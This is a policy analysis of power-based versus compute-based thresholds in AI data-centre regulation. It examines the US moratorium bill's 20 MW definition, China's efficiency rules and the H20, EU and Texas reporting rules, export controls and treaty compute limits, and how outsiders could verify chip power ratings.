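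If the regulator knows which chips a site holds, it can estimate the site's computing capacity much more closely than an upper bound would. Epoch AI often has to estimate a data centre's capacity from outside. It counts the fans on the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimates how many watts of computing equipment they could cool, and works out the likely chip from what the owner has been buying. It then divides the power by the chip's TDP, with an allowance for the rest of the equipment, to get the number of chips. The group expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

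For 20 MW of GB200s, this method gives about 9,600 chips and 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, using a TDP of 1,200 W and Epoch AI's allowance of 1.74. That is within 4 per cent of the result calculated from the rack's reported power. But if the regulator assumed GB200s at a site that held CloudMatrix systems, it would overestimate the site's speed by a factor of more than two, even if it measured the site's power exactly.

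## Laws and proposals that set limits in watts

A bill in the US Congress would halt work on data centres above 20 MW, and EU law requires operators to report on sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. Both thresholds apply to the power of a whole site, so a chip's thermal design power (TDP) matters only if somebody adds up equipment ratings to get the site's figure. China's efficiency rules come closest to grading individual chips, though the published versions grade servers. US export controls and the main treaty proposals use measures of computation instead of watts.

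| Rule | What triggers it | Level | Who supplies the number | Does chip TDP enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US moratorium bill (not passed) | Rated capacity or peak load of a site | Over 20 MW, plus dense racks or liquid cooling | Not stated; the Secretary of Energy may verify it | Only if equipment ratings make up the total |
| China's equipment rules | Efficiency grade of a server | "Energy-saving" grade | Apparently the server maker | Not in the published documents |
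| EU energy reporting | Power demand of installed IT equipment | 500 kW | The operator | Possibly, through equipment ratings |
| Texas grid connection law | Total load at one site | 75 MW | The customer asking for a connection | No |
| US export controls (2023 version) | Processing performance and performance density of a chip | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | The maker or exporter | No |
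| MIRI draft treaty | Computing capacity | 16 H100s | The chips' owner or government | No |

### The 20 MW moratorium bill

Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, on sharing AI's economic gains, and on data centres' effects on electricity bills and the environment. Representative Ocasio-Cortez's House version (2026) uses the same definition of an AI data centre.

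A site can meet that definition in two ways. One is through its use, if it develops or runs AI models "at scale". The other is through its physical design, and has two parts:

1. The site has a "maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load" of more than 20 MW.
2. It can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack, or it can cool hardware by circulating liquid to individual components or submerging them.

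Rated capacity and peak load are different quantities, and the bill defines neither. Take a site with 2,000 H100 servers, which hold 16,000 accelerators, and suppose the building adds 10 per cent for cooling and losses:

| Way of counting | Power | Over 20 MW? |
|---|---|---|
| Combined TDP of the accelerators | 11.2 MW | No |
| Combined rating of the servers | 20.4 MW | Yes |
| Server ratings plus building overhead | 22.4 MW | Yes |
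| Highest measured draw of the servers | 17.5 MW | No |
| Highest measured draw plus building overhead | 19.3 MW | No |

The measured rows use 8.76 kW per server, the highest reading in the H100 tests described earlier. All the servers are unlikely to reach that level at the same moment, so 19.3 MW is probably a little high. But if a hot afternoon raised the overhead from 10 to 15 per cent, the figure would be 20.1 MW, just over the limit.

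The bill joins the two quantities with "or", so this site would count because of its rating alone. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, mentions only the peak load. Under that wording, the site would not meet the physical test. The summary also replaces the 20 kW figure with "high-performance server racks". Only the bill's own text would have legal force, but the summary seems to treat the rating and the peak load as interchangeable.

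It makes sense to include a rating in a ban on construction because an unbuilt data centre has a design figure but no peak load to measure. An existing site whose owner wants to upgrade it has both.

It is harder to tell which equipment's capacity counts. The definition covers buildings, equipment and "other stationary items, such as server racks", so "rated capacity" could refer to the grid connection, the transformers or the sum of everything plugged in. These can differ a lot. At a site with 95 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, the racks would total 21.6 MW at their maximum setting, but the operator could run them all at the lower setting on about 18 MW. Some sites have two separate power feeds in case one fails. If each feed can carry 12 MW and the site never uses more than 12 MW in total, its rated capacity could be 12 or 24 MW.

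Peak load also depends on the period over which power is averaged. An accelerator can exceed its rating by 50% for a few milliseconds, while electricity companies usually charge large customers for their highest average over 15 or 30 minutes. The proposed law doesn't specify a period, though the choice matters less for a whole building than for one chip.

If the courts took rated capacity to mean the capacity of the supply equipment, the limit would be fairly hard to game. An owner who installs 19.9 MW of transformers can't draw much more than that for long, whereas an owner who lowers the power limit on a set of chips can raise it again the next day. A regulator could also read the figure from the electrical drawings, without relying on a chip maker's test methods.

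Another bill before Congress, *H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act*, might help with definitions. According to House Science Committee Republicans, it would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to improve how data centre energy use is measured and reported, and would support standardized metrics.

#### Which sites the definition catches

The physical test has no AI criterion, so it would also cover other large computing sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Some miners cool their machines by submerging them in liquid. A liquid-cooled mine of that size would legally be an AI data centre even if it had never run an AI model, and so would a large enough liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting.

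The 20 kW condition does little to narrow this down. Two H100 servers have a combined rating of 20.4 kW, so almost any site built for AI will have racks that qualify. Read literally, the condition also applies to an ordinary 30 MW data centre with one dense rack. An AI company could try to avoid it by putting one air-cooled server in each rack and limiting the power supplied to each rack, but it would need about twice as many racks. Even then, the site could still count because of its use.

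The first route, use "at scale", has no minimum wattage, and the bill doesn't define the phrase. A 5 MW site that runs a popular chatbot might well qualify, so an AI company could stay under 20 MW and still be covered by the moratorium. The power threshold would matter most for a building whose purpose is unknown or disputed, and using a rough measure is reasonable in those cases.

The bill also limits how far an owner can split up a project. It adds together sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected" and under common control, so two 12 MW buildings side by side would count as 24 MW. A landlord who rents space to eight tenants at 3 MW each would have a 24 MW site. The meaning of "otherwise connected" is less clear. If a fibre-optic cable is enough, most of a large cloud company's data centres could count as one site. If it isn't, a developer could train a model across several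 distant 19 MW sites and rely on the vagueness of "at scale".

The 20 MW figure doesn't formally apply to the bill's export ban. The ban covers computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws, but the 20 MW definition of an AI data centre applies only to the section on the moratorium. The export section doesn't define the term or set a threshold for a chip's power or speed.

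#### Checking the figure

The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering each site's energy and water use, "thermal outputs", noise and jobs, among other things. The Secretary could verify information by issuing subpoenas, sending written questions, inspecting sites and making future permits conditional on compliance.

These are strong powers, although the Secretary wouldn't have to use them and the bill sets no fines. But the reports don't have to include rated capacity or peak load, the two figures used to decide whether a site counts. Energy use is a poor substitute because it reflects average load. A site that drew 20 MW throughout a 91-day quarter would use 43.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site that peaked at 21 MW but averaged 70 per cent of that would use only 32.1 GWh, and dividing by the hours would make it look like a 14.7 MW site.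 The Secretary could ask for the missing figures but would first need to define them.

The report on thermal output is useful because heat output should roughly match electricity use, and a large gap would give inspectors a reason to visit. The bill doesn't require a count of chips, and without one the Secretary couldn't work out how much computation a site performs.

Whether 20 MW is a sensible trigger depends on which of the bill's aims it is meant to serve. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports Representative Chellie Pingree's complaint at a November 2026 press conference that data centres were "straining our grid" and driving up energy costs. That complaint is about power use, which a limit in watts measures directly. The bill's findings also quote warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. For those risks, watts are a proxy for computation,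 and most new generations of chips can do more computation with the same 20 MW.

#### Where the bill stands

Neither version has left committee. LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US SB4214* (2026) lists the Senate bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce Committee on 25 March 2026. The House version went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). It had nine cosponsors at that point, whom Ocasio-Cortez's office names in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

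Political support for a moratorium has grown since then. House Democrats called for the bill's passage on 17 November, two weeks after the party won control of both chambers in the midterm elections. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had also called for a moratorium the week before, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it, which would give them a chance to define their terms.

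### China's efficiency rules and the H20

China's rules set a minimum efficiency instead of a maximum size, so a builder can use a lot of power as long as the equipment does enough work with it. This is nearly the reverse of a compute threshold, since it encourages more computation per megawatt.

In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner, wanted companies building or expanding data centres to use only chips that met an efficiency requirement. NVIDIA's H20, a less powerful accelerator that the company designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls, did not meet it.

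Harici's *Beijing's energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*, which retells the report in detail, adds that the requirement dated from 2024 and that a breach could lead to an inspection and a fine. For several months, officials had quietly discouraged Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent from buying the H20, but they weren't enforcing the rule strictly and sales remained strong. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing's New Green Rules* (2025) reports that two Intel accelerators, the HL328 and HL388, also failed to meet the requirement. Quartz reported that NVIDIA had told the Financial Times that its products offered "superb energy efficiency".

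None of these accounts names the document or gives the efficiency a chip had to reach. Two official documents from 2024 fit the description fairly well, but neither contains a figure for a chip.

The NDRC notice *关于发布《重点用能产品设备能效先进水平、节能水平和准入水平（2024年版）》的通知* (2024) sets three efficiency levels for 43 kinds of equipment, from transformers to rice cookers. "Market entry" is the legal minimum for sale, "energy-saving" is at least grade 2 under the relevant standard, and "advanced" is at least grade 1. Since April 2024, the main equipment in companies' new and expanded projects has had to reach the energy-saving level, and officials consider this when they review a project's energy use. The list includes servers and whole data centres but has no category for AI chips.

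Under the Chinese government's July 2024 action plan for greener data centres (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*), builders of new and expanded data centres are to use servers that reach the energy-saving level in two standards: GB 43630-2023, the mandatory national standard for servers, and T/CECA-G 0284-2024, an industry standard for efficiency "leaders". Officials are also to speed up work on a standard for energy efficiency per unit of computing, so a general one apparently didn't exist yet.

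The mandatory standard may not apply to AI servers. The consultation draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Minimum allowable values of energy efficiency and energy efficiency grades for servers* (2023), covers general-purpose servers with one or two central processors. It excludes high-performance computing systems and servers fitted only with accelerators. According to Judge's *China* (2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, the final standard also excludes high-performance systems. The draft refers to an international standard for testing how much work a server does per unit of energy, which suggests that the grade depends on measured power rather than TDP.

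The chip requirement that the Financial Times described could therefore come from the industry standard or from unpublished guidance to companies. Either way, the mandatory standard doesn't show how officials decided that the H20 fails.

#### Why the definition of power matters here

A simple test would divide a chip's peak speed by its TDP. According to widely reported specifications, the H20 has a peak of 148 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and a TDP of 400 W, or 0.37 trillion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. The H20 scores lower because NVIDIA cut its arithmetic speed by about 85 per cent to satisfy US rules, while its power rating fell by only 43 per cent.

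A company can improve such a ratio by changing the firmware. Slowing a chip by 10 per cent, with the small drop in voltage described earlier, gives about 11 per cent more work per watt of switching power. Harici reports that NVIDIA had prepared changes that would make the H20 comply but also make it less competitive. Harici doesn't describe the changes, but a lower power limit would have that effect. If the test used the peak speed and TDP from the datasheet, NVIDIA might improve the ratio even more by lowering the TDP and leaving the stated peak unchanged.

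The choice of test may also explain why the news reports contradict each other. According to Harici, Huawei's products fit Beijing's green agenda better than NVIDIA's. But Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency* (2025), which also relies on the Financial Times, describes Chinese chips as 30 to 50 per cent less power-efficient than the H20.

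A regulator's choice of test can largely determine whether Huawei's chips or the H20 rank as more efficient. Huawei's CloudMatrix system reaches about 0.54 trillion FLOP/s per watt, even when the figure includes its network and processors, so it beats the H20 on peak arithmetic per watt. The H20 has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed, which helps when a model is answering users, and it may do more of that work per watt than a Huawei chip.

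#### What happened afterwards

The rule covered only new and expanded data centres, so some buyers got around it by replacing older chips with H20s at existing sites. China then turned to more direct methods. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) says that in August 2025 the authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than...* describes a reported quota requiring operators to get more than 50 percent of their chips domestically. The quota began in Shanghai and, according to an industry adviser, became mandatory nationwide.

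The 2024 action plan had proposed looking into higher electricity prices for inefficient data centres, but by November 2025 Wccftech was reporting subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for companies using Chinese accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute* attributes the subsidies to companies' complaints about the cost of running domestic chips, which use more energy for the same work.

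Those subsidies are hard to reconcile with a strict efficiency rule. The H20 requirement looks at least partly like a way to favour domestic suppliers, though the official documents also contain ordinary energy-saving measures, such as a maximum power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 for new large data centres. Performance per watt suits industrial policy because it sounds technical and gives officials considerable freedom to choose the workload and the power figure. A published test would remove much of that freedom.

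### Reporting and connection rules

The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires annual reporting by data centres whose installed IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. Operators supply the power demand figure, which excludes cooling. They must also report the site's energy use, water use and reuse of waste heat. The requirement doesn't limit a site's growth.

The word "installed" suggests that servers count even when they are idle. The number of H100 servers needed to reach 500 kW varies moderately with the power figure used for each one: 50 at NVIDIA's rating of 10.2 kW, 58 at the highest measured draw, and 65 at the average draw during the heaviest measured training run. A company with 450 accelerators might therefore have to report using the rating but not using either measured figure. The rating is still accurate enough for this purpose, since the worst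 outcome is an unnecessary or missing report.

The EU is also considering limits based on PUE. Judge describes a proposal that would require new data centres from 2027 to have a design PUE of 1.3 and achieve 1.4 in operation within three years, while older sites would have until 2030 to reach 1.5. Because PUE is a ratio, these requirements would not limit how much power a site can use.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption, with no minimum in watts or watt-hours. A developer that doesn't know the consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used, which could mean multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's TDP. This estimate can be far off, but an error matters less than it would in a threshold because the Act doesn't attach a ban or a higher tier of duties to the result.

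Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, sets conditions for customers who ask to connect or expand a load of 75 MW or more at one site. Customers state the size of the load in their requests. They have some incentive to state it accurately, because they can't run the whole site if they ask for too little and face extra costs if they ask for too much. The law applies to any large load, including factories, because its purpose is to protect the grid.

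### Rules that count computation instead

US export controls deal with individual chips, and could easily have used power. The version that the US Commerce Department issued in October 2023 uses two other measures. The first is total processing performance:

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, in 16-bit arithmetic. It scores the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because it is twice as fast but each operation counts for half as much. The score therefore depends much less on number format than plain FLOP/s does. The controls apply to data centre chips that score 4,800 or more.

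The second measure, performance density, is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops a maker from avoiding the limit by selling several small, fast chips in place of a large one. A score of 1,600 triggers the controls if the density is at least 5.92. Chips somewhat below these levels fall into a second tier with lighter restrictions.

The H20 shows how closely a maker can design a chip to such limits. Its score is 148 × 16, or 2,368, and the second tier starts at 2,400. If it has the H100's chip area of 814 square millimetres, as industry reports say, its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that score would enter the tier. The H20 met America's limit on performance but then fell short of China's reported requirement for performance per watt.

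Design changes can affect both American measures, but both are harder to alter after a sale than a power limit. An inspector can open a chip and measure its area with a microscope, and can test its speed on a few programs. TDP would also have been a poor choice because it is a poor guide to arithmetic speed. The H20's TDP is 400 W, more than half the H100's 700 W, but the H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed.

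#### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Proposals for international limits on AI development also count operations or chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four specify thresholds, none in watts. The lowest threshold for a training ban is 10^24 FLOP, in a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25 FLOP. The highest threshold is 10^27 FLOP, in separate proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre.

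Three of the proposals also limit computing capacity. The next table converts those limits into power, using 16-bit speeds, the H100 server's rating and the reported 145 kW for a GB200 rack:

| Capacity threshold | Proposal | What happens above it | Power with H100 servers | Power with GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | MIRI draft | Monitoring | 20 kW | 13 kW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 129 kW | 81 kW |
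| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre | Licence | 1.3 MW | 0.8 MW |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 12.9 MW | 8.1 MW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre | Ban | 129 MW | 81 MW |

The MIRI draft would start monitoring at about a thousandth of the moratorium bill's 20 MW, or roughly one rack at the bill's 20 kW mark. The 20 MW figure falls between the two proposed bans on capacity, so a site just below it could exceed Miotti and colleagues' limit while staying well within Aguirre's.

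Counting chips makes sense for a treaty with limits this low. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a site with 100 H100s draws only about 100 kW, which is normal for a mid-sized commercial customer, of which the United States has millions. Chips are easier to trace because only a few companies make the advanced parts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide tally of 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers using public information had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them.

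Five of the eight proposals would still monitor electricity use to find undeclared data centres. An unusual load would give inspectors a reason to look inside a building, and the chips they found there would determine whether it broke the rules.

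## Whether an outsider can check a maker's rating

An outside laboratory can measure an AI server's power draw to within about 1 per cent, but it usually can't show that a maker's thermal design power (TDP) rating is wrong. Makers don't publish the workload, temperature, averaging time or margin behind the rating, so they can explain away almost any conflicting reading.

### Measuring power and disproving a rating

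Measuring a server's power draw is routine. SPEC's *Power and Performance Benchmark Methodology* (2025), a guide from a consortium that writes computer benchmarks, calls for a power analyser between the electricity supply and the machine. The analyser must log at least one reading a second, have a total uncertainty below 1 per cent on alternating current, and have been calibrated within the past year. The tester measures the power drawn through all the server's cords at once, including those of spare power supplies.

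One per cent of the 8.48 kW that the H100 server drew in Brookhaven's heaviest stress test is 85 W, or about 11 W per accelerator. Determining how much of the 8.48 kW went to the accelerators is harder. A plug-in card takes its power through a slot and a cable, where a laboratory can attach sensors. An H100 module shares a board with seven others, so the laboratory would need a specially wired board or have to rely on the module's built-in sensor.

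Researchers disagree about how far to trust built-in sensors. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) describes them as accurate and uses them because they work on many systems without physical access to the hardware. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* found that results depend heavily on which software interface is used to read a GPU's power. Built-in sensors may be good enough for comparing two AI models on the same GPU, since an error would affect both, but not for checking the maker's rating.

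Even a perfect measurement may not show that a rating is wrong. Newkirk and colleagues found low average power use in H100 servers, which is consistent with NVIDIA's rating because the rating isn't a prediction of typical use. Low readings also can't prove that a rating is too high, since a program nobody has tried might draw more power.

High readings are more informative, but only if they last. Millisecond peaks like the MI300X's don't contradict a rating that limits average power. If an H100 module averaged 737 W for ten minutes, that would be evidence against a 700 W limit, though NVIDIA could reply that the unit was faulty, that the meter had included parts outside the module, or that the rating allows for some error. A desktop processor's TDP is even harder to disprove, because the processor can exceed it for long periods and remain within the maker's specification.

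Outsiders also often know too little about the hardware. Without detailed parts lists, Newkirk and colleagues could only approximate the differences between their two kinds of H100 server.

### What a checkable rating would specify

An outsider can check a rating once it states the conditions under which it should hold. The right-hand column gives examples of what a rule could require.

| Condition | Problem if the rule leaves it open | Example of a rule |
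|---|---|---|
| Workload | The maker can call the test program unrealistic | A named version of a matrix-multiplication program, run for 30 minutes |
| Measurement boundary | The two sides count different parts | All power entering the module |
| Temperature | Better cooling can change the result | Coolant entering at 40 °C, within half a degree |
| Firmware setting | The maker can test at a lower power limit | The highest limit that the firmware accepts |
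| Averaging time | A brief peak looks like a breach, or a long average hides one | The highest average over any full second |
| Sample size | One unit may be unusual | Four units, chosen by the laboratory |
| Tolerance | Every small difference leads to a dispute | The rating fails if the result is more than 3 per cent above it |

Under these rules, a 700 W rating would mean that the module never averages more than 721 W over a full second in the test, a claim that a laboratory could disprove in an afternoon if it were false.

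A fixed, public test program gives different laboratories comparable results, but it also lets makers know exactly what to prepare for. In *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) warn that vendors may optimize hardware for benchmarks and neglect other work. SPEC recommends banning changes that reduce power only during the benchmark. Such a ban could be hard to enforce on accelerators because their makers already offer different power settings for different kinds of work. A regulator could publish the program but keep some of the matrix sizes secret until the test.

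SPEC suggests a minimum temperature of 20 °C for the air entering a server and no maximum. Warmer air generally raises power use, so a company that wants a low power figure has no reason to heat the room. SPEC recommends a similar minimum for liquid coolant.

The sample matters because, as SPEC warns, two servers with identical specifications can draw different amounts of power. SPEC recommends a rule against choosing unusually good components for the test. Accelerators with an enforced power limit should vary less in power than in speed, since the firmware holds every chip to the same sensor reading. Most of the variation in watts would then come from the sensors, and testing a few units would probably be enough to reveal a consistent bias.

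### Existing tests and whether they cover AI accelerators

Four established procedures come close to what a regulator would need. None of them tests an accelerator's TDP.

| Procedure | What it measures | Who takes the readings | Does it cover AI accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Power | Average power or energy on standard AI tasks | The company submitting the result | Yes, but few companies submit |
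| SPEC's SERT 2 | Efficiency of general-purpose servers | Usually the server maker or a test laboratory | It has no AI workload |
| Green500 | Efficiency of supercomputers in 64-bit arithmetic | The supercomputer's owner or builder | Only as part of the whole machine |
| EU ecodesign rules | Idle power, efficiency and power supplies of servers | The maker, with official checks | Mostly exempt |

#### MLPerf Power

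MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf speed benchmarks and an optional power test that goes with them. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024), in *MLPerf Power*, describe the procedure for servers that run a trained model:

1. A separate computer synchronizes its clock with the server's and connects to a power analyser that SPEC has approved.
2. The server does a trial run to find the highest current and voltage, so that the tester can fix the analyser's range. An analyser that changes range during a test can lose data.
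3. The server runs the task for at least 60 seconds, repeating it if necessary, while the other computer records the power.
4. The tester averages the readings and divides the server's speed by that average, which gives the amount of work per joule.

Training clusters are too large for this method, so companies use their own monitoring systems. They take readings from each node, or from a power distribution unit if everything it supplies is working on the same job. They must document how accurate the readings are, and they may estimate the power of network switches if they explain how.

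A review committee checks the results before MLCommons publishes them with their documentation. Outsiders can then reuse the data, as Newkirk and colleagues did with Sustainable Metal Cloud's submission. But for training, the figures the committee reviews come from the submitter's own instruments.

The procedure also leaves out storage servers and the building's cooling. It counts the power used by fans inside an air-cooled server but not by pumps outside a liquid-cooled one, so the comparison favours liquid cooling. Tschand and colleagues describe measuring cooling power as future work.

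Companies can tune the systems they submit to MLPerf for speed or for efficiency. In one comparison on similar hardware, software changes improved efficiency by up to 28 per cent while reducing performance by less than 1 per cent. A law that used MLPerf results would therefore have to specify which configuration counts.

Few companies submit power results. Only 12 of the 1,841 that Tschand and colleagues analysed were for training. The September 2025 round for running trained models had two power submissions, one of them for a data centre system, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). TPC, another industry body, also has an AI benchmark with an optional energy measure, but in May 2026 it listed no energy results for the current version (TPC, 2026). A regulator therefore can't expect makers to volunteer the data, even though methods for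 measuring it exist.

MLPerf Power measures average power draw on useful tasks, so it can't test a claim about maximum power. Tschand and colleagues, many of whom work for chip makers such as NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, call the belief that TDP reflects actual power use one of the field's "myths".

#### SPEC's server tests

SPEC's Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT) is the closest thing to an official test for servers. ENERGY STAR's *How to Measure Server Efficiency with SERT* describes eleven small test programs, and DatacenterDynamics' *SPEC forms international group to set data center performance standards* gives a running time of about two and a half hours. SERT produces a single score for work done per watt. According to SPEC Research Group (2026), programmes in the United States, the EU and Japan use the current version, SERT 2, which is the only server efficiency tool that complies with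 the international standard ISO/IEC 21836:2020.

The score depends heavily on how SPEC combines the measurements. In an example from a related SPEC benchmark, a server draws 119 W at full load and 56.7 W when idle. It performs 1,601 operations per second per watt at full load, but its official score is 1,064 because the calculation also includes nine lighter loads and the idle period. Counting light loads and idle time is reasonable for an office server that is often lightly used, but less reasonable for an AI server that trains models around the clock.

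SERT 2 has no AI workload. According to SPEC's *SERT 3 Suite*, SPEC plans to add AI and heavy accelerator use in SERT 3, which was already in development in September 2024. SPEC's *SERT Suite* page, archived in August 2026, still lists SERT 3 as in development. In 2019, von Kistowski, Pais and colleagues, a group that included employees of AMD, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had already described comparisons of the energy efficiency of GPU workloads as challenging.

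SERT has some features that would suit a legal rating. SPEC limits the change in a server's score between minor versions of the tool to 3 per cent, and the US Environmental Protection Agency is among the bodies that verify the tool independently. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA belong to SPEC's power research group. They have the necessary expertise and a reason to object if a rival's figure looks too good. But if a law made low ratings valuable, all three would benefit from a lenient test.

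#### The Green500

The Green500 ranks supercomputers by the FLOP/s per watt they achieve while solving a large system of equations. Its measurement rules have three levels of strictness. The basic level lets the owner measure a sample of the machine and scale up the result, while the strictest requires continuous measurement of the whole machine.

The basic level of these rules used to let owners measure power during only part of the run and on as little as one sixty-fourth of the machine. Scogland and colleagues (2015), in *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements*, found that the choice of timing could change the result by up to 20 per cent, and that small samples could add another 10 to 15 per cent. The rules now require owners to measure a larger sample over the whole main part of the run.

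Many Green500 machines contain AI accelerators, but the test uses 64-bit arithmetic, and AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The test also gives one result for the whole computer, including its processors and network, so an outsider can't use it to confirm the rating of a single chip.

#### EU ecodesign rules

The EU's ecodesign regulation for servers, adopted in 2019, is the most useful legal model because it includes a procedure for official checks. The maker tests its own product and declares the results. A national authority can then test one unit. If that unit fails, the authority tests three more, and the average of those three results determines whether the server model complies.

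The authority allows a server's idle power to be up to 10 per cent above the declared value, and its efficiency score to be up to 10 per cent below. For power supplies, measured efficiency may be up to 2 per cent below the declared figure. Makers aren't allowed to use these tolerances to declare better values than they measured.

That ban is hard to enforce. With a 10 per cent tolerance, a maker could declare 637 W for an accelerator that draws 700 W and still pass. A 10 MW limit on total rated power would then allow about 15,700 accelerators instead of 14,300. Modern meters are accurate enough to allow a narrower tolerance.

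The 2019 regulation wouldn't catch such a maker anyway. It exempts servers designed for high-performance computing or deep learning, and servers with built-in accelerators, from its idle-power and efficiency limits. Their power supplies still have to comply.

#### Newer work on AI energy standards

Standards bodies have begun to address AI's energy use, but mostly for whole AI systems. The EU AI Act directs the Commission to request European standards on reporting AI's resource use, including energy consumption. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published a technical report on AI and environmental sustainability in 2025, but it sets no requirements. IEEE, an engineers' association, has started a project, P7100, on measuring AI's environmental impacts. None of these efforts is designed to establish a chip's maximum power.

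### What changes when a law relies on the rating

At present, a maker that publishes too low a TDP risks unhappy customers. A legal limit in watts would give some customers a reason to want a low rating, because they could buy more chips before the law applied to them.

Without changing the chip, the maker could lower its default power limit or rate it at a setting that uses less power. NVIDIA reportedly prepared similar changes to make its H20 comply with China's efficiency rules. The loss of speed can be small. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) cites experiments at a supercomputing centre in which capping GPUs at 90 per cent of peak power made training take 3 per cent longer.

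If lowering the H100's power limit from 700 W to 630 W slowed each chip by about 3 per cent, the number that fit under a 20 MW limit on accelerators would rise from about 28,600 to 31,700. Together they would perform about 8 per cent more computation.

A maker that lowers a chip's power limit to reduce its rating isn't cheating if the change is permanent, since the chip would draw less power. If the owner can restore the old limit, the law would need to count the highest limit the firmware accepts and require the maker to report any later update that raises it.

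#### Fuel-consumption tests for cars

European cars show what can happen to a self-declared rating once laws depend on it. In 2009 the EU set binding targets for the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, and many countries based car taxes on the same emissions figures. Carmakers arranged the laboratory tests that produced these figures, and an approval authority or its agent oversaw them.

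The test allowed carmakers to choose a laboratory temperature anywhere from 20 to 30 °C, and a warmer laboratory reduces fuel use. They could also declare a value up to 4 per cent below the one they measured. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, compared the official figures with fuel records from ordinary drivers. It found that real emissions were about 8 per cent above the official figures for cars sold in 2001 and about 39 per cent above for those sold in 2017. Allowances like these caused only part of the gap, because the test also did not cover air conditioning and other equipment that had become more common.

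The EU introduced a more realistic test in September 2017 and extended it to nearly all new cars a year later. It also required new cars to carry devices that record their fuel use. Data from cars registered in 2021 showed that petrol cars used about 24 per cent more fuel than their official figures and diesel cars about 18 per cent more. Plug-in hybrids emitted around three and a half times the official amount, largely because people charged them less often than the test assumed.

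Outside measurements exposed the problem, and a stricter test reduced it for ordinary cars. But the plug-in hybrid figures show that even a carefully specified test can be badly wrong when it is based on a poor assumption about how people use the product. A chip's maximum power is less prone to this error because it doesn't depend on the owner's habits, although the chip's average daily power use does.

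### The case for using ratings anyway

Makers have good commercial reasons not to understate a rating, because customers use it to choose cables, circuit breakers and cooling. If 100 racks that each draw 227 kW had ratings 10 per cent too low, the builder would provide about 2.3 MW too little power. The chips would slow down or trip the breakers, and the customer would demand an explanation. Data centre operators also have meters and engineers, so they can check what they bought far more easily than car drivers can.

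The available measurements suggest that this pressure works. None of the H100 servers in the tests described earlier exceeded its 10.2 kW rating. SPEC describes the maximum power figures on equipment labels as "usually quite liberal", meaning they tend to be too high. This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator concerned mainly about understated ratings.

However, the pressure protects customers but not regulators, because a maker could give customers an accurate figure for planning in confidential documents and publish a lower one for legal purposes. A law could require the legal rating to match the figure that engineers use to design the power supply and cooling, with penalties for any difference. The regulator could then compare the declared rating with the building's electrical drawings.

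Audits would need to be selective because the hardware is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, which puts a 227 kW rack and its share of the building at about $8.6 million. Testing four racks, as the ecodesign procedure could require, would tie up about $35 million of equipment. An inspector could instead test a few racks at a customer's site before they go into service. AI accelerators also come in far fewer models than ordinary servers, so a small team could probably cover most of the market.

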